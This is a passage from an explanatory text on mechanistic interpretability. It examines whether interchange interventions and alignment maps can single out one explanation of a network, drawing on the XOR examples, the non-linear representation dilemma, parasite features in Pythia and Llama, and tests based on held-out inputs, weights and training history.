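3. Do the same in the network, copying the part of the hidden layer that is supposed to hold the variable.
4. Check whether the two answers agree.

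The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Interventions can distinguish the two XOR networks from the first section, even though the networks give the same outputs on all four inputs. The difference network passes the test perfectly for the algorithm "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)", with one neuron for each bracket. The sum network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), passes it perfectly for "(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)". Neither network can pass for the other's algorithm. The difference network, for example, gives (0,0) and (1,1) the same hidden vector, so its hidden layer does not encode whether "x₁ or x₂" is true.

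In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own neuron. Researchers therefore apply an invertible alignment map φ to the hidden vector h, swap some of the coordinates of φ(h), and return to the original coordinates with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. If φ works for one network, φQ⁻¹ works for the same network after the coordinate change Q, provided φQ⁻¹ is also an allowed map. The choice of allowed maps matters a great deal.

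### Why unrestricted maps match almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, we can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
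- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. We let φ send the hidden vector of input k to (k, k). Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can calculate any variable of any algorithm from the first coordinate alone. Copying that coordinate from input 5 (the source) into input 2 (the base) gives (5, 2). No input produces this point, so we can let φ⁻¹ send it to any unused hidden vector for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused vectors, because uncountably many hidden vectors give each answer and the table needs only countably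 many.

The second assumption is the least certain to hold. Both XOR networks violate it, so neither can be matched to the other's algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it. They also found no violations in the small ReLU networks they trained.

Such maps can be found in practice. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities first and then compares them. With φ restricted to orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), this algorithm matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the network had combined the equalities by then. With a flexible nonlinear φ, the match was nearly perfect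 in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the equalities were combined. The most flexible map reached a match of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to that model almost perfectly at every step, including the first.

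A model that can't do the task can pass because the test scores its answers after an edit, and φ⁻¹ determines which activations the edit produces. We then credit the model with computation that the map performs. The previous section raised the same objection to overly flexible probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how flexible a probe should be.

Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees. In the equality task, an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the hidden layer did contain the vector, so the paper attributes the result to a map that was too small.

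### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. They trained a network small enough to check them all, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR and searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. The researchers labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate. They accepted a set of labels as consistent if translating each neuron's activation into a logical value gave the same result as translating its inputs and applying the gate. The second search began with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables.

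| What they counted | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors | 85 |
| Labellings of those circuits | Consistent with the activations | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms | Perfect interchange accuracy | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements. As the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five, the median number of labellings across many networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelling.

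The labellings are less worrying than their number suggests. In another XOR network, two neurons in the first layer act as NAND (off only when both inputs are on) and NOR (on only when both are off). A neuron in the next layer is on unless both of these neurons are off. We can label it "NAND or NOR" or simply "a copy of NAND", because the two labels differ only when NAND is off and NOR is on, which never happens. We could distinguish them with an edit that forced this combination, as with OR and XOR above, but the consistency test doesn't involve edits. The same neuron also has three levels of activation, and a higher threshold changes its label to "NAND but not NOR".

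The placements are harder to dismiss because they have already passed a test with interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas equivalent to XOR in that second network, and interventions ruled out all but four, which had perfect placements.

Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the perfect circuits in a language model this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

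### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to the proof is to forbid the maps it relies on. A linear map can't work as a lookup table, because where it sends the vectors of a basis determines where it sends every other vector. In the largest Pythia model, the restricted map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance through training, although it was sometimes higher.

This assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, but in BlueDot's puzzle the "country" feature was stored nonlinearly at one layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, so the assumption may be a good one for such models. A linear search can't test it, though, because a failed search could mean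 either that the variable is absent or that it is stored nonlinearly.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how this happens. Suppose a hidden layer has two numbers, g for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and n for its grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The network chooses a plural verb when n is above zero and ignores g. We test it on singular subjects with the alignment map φ(g, n) = (g + n, g):

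- "Man" has the hidden vector (−1,−1), which φ sends to (−2,−1).
- "Woman" has the hidden vector (1,−1), which φ sends to (0,1).
- Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (0,−1), which φ⁻¹ turns into g = −1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural.
- The opposite swap gives g = 1 and n = −3, so the verb stays singular.

The map measures gender along one direction and uses it to push the hidden vector along another, which makes it look as if female subjects cause plural verbs. The paper calls the result a parasite feature and proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output.

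The researchers found this false gender rule in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. The rule is easy to reject because the model doesn't follow it on unedited sentences. Their second case is more serious. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it. For example, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and at the best layer such edits usually had the intended effect.

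However, when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion. But the positions of the prompts also fit a parasite, because one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten.

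We could restrict φ to rotations, which are harder to fool, though *Parasite Features* proves a similar theorem for them under stricter conditions. A rotation has to read and change a variable along the same direction. In the original two-input network, this works for the first output, which depends only on the first neuron. The altered network computes the same function, but there we have to read the first output along (1,−1) and move along (1,0) to change it without affecting the second output. No rotation can do both. Restricting φ to rotations therefore makes sense in the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, where only rotations and reflections are free. In a ReLU layer, where each neuron's scale is arbitrary, the result can depend on that scale. General linear maps avoid this by letting the directions for reading and writing differ, but parasites depend on that same difference.

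*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes systems whose correct high-level explanation is agreed, writes the maps by hand, and checks which measures score the right explanation highest. One measure based on causal abstraction passed every test, while related ones did worse. This suggests that much of the difficulty in singling out one explanation comes from searching for a map. For a language model, we rarely know the right map in advance.

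### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table has no entries for inputs outside its training data, so we can rule out memorised maps by requiring an explanation to work on new inputs. This works only if we know which differences between training and test inputs matter. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Testing only on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this failure. A correct explanation can also fail the test if its map was trained on too few examples.

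Parasite features pass the usual version of this test, which uses held-out examples. The results for both Pythia-1B and Llama come from such examples. A direction that separates men from women in one set of sentences can do so in new sentences too.

The explanation a search finds can also change with the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports earlier findings that a common search method returns noticeably different circuits when the prompts are paraphrased, and it proposes a method that guarantees a stable circuit under limited changes to the dataset. This makes results reproducible and less dependent on the particular dataset, but it doesn't make them unique, because a method that always picked the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be perfectly stable.

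### Evidence from weights and training

The weights can show whether a supposed variable has any route to the output. *Parasite Features* describes a neuron that records gender but has no outgoing weights. An alignment map can exploit this neuron, but inspecting the weights reveals that it can't affect the output. Real cases are less clear, because every later layer can read every direction of the residual stream. We also have to use quantities that don't depend on coordinates, such as an attention head's product W_q·W_kᵀ.

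If a network is no larger than its task requires, its weights may allow few alternative explanations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that minimality rules out many needlessly complicated networks that compute the same function, and that the remaining exceptions are confined to rare combinations of weights. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but trained networks are usually larger than their task requires. Preferring the smallest explanation of a large network doesn't make the network itself minimal, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation.

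Training history is a useful control. If the same search for a variable also succeeds on an untrained copy of the network, its success on the trained one is weak evidence. A variable that becomes detectable just as the model learns the task is a better candidate, though this test requires copies of the model saved during training and assumes that the variable and the skill develop together. Studying the history can also lead us to explanations we would otherwise miss, as with Cammarata's neuron for "diy". But two networks with the same weights respond identically to every edit, however they were trained, so history can only make an explanation of the current computation more or less plausible.

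### Accepting several explanations

We may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations of a network to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues likewise judge understanding by whether it helps us predict behaviour or meet practical goals (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). On this view, any explanation that lets us predict and steer the model well enough is acceptable.

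Some explanations that appear to compete make the same claim. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts all the alignments that give the same interpretation into one class. Two alignments that differ only by a change of coordinates are not rival theories of what the network computes. If we cared only about the algorithm and not its location, the 159 placements in the XOR network would reduce to two. But an explanation also has to be detailed enough to be useful. The paper notes that every model has a trivial explanation, in which effectively a single variable stands for the whole computation.

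Accepting several explanations assumes that they will still agree in the situations where we use them. OR and XOR described the difference network equally well until we switched both neurons on. Similarly, somebody who only wants to change the tens digit can use the carry variable in Llama, since editing it usually works. But deleting its two dimensions spoiled very few of the sums that need a carry, and it should have spoiled many if the model got its carries from them. Whether two explanations predict equally well therefore depends on which edits we compare them on.
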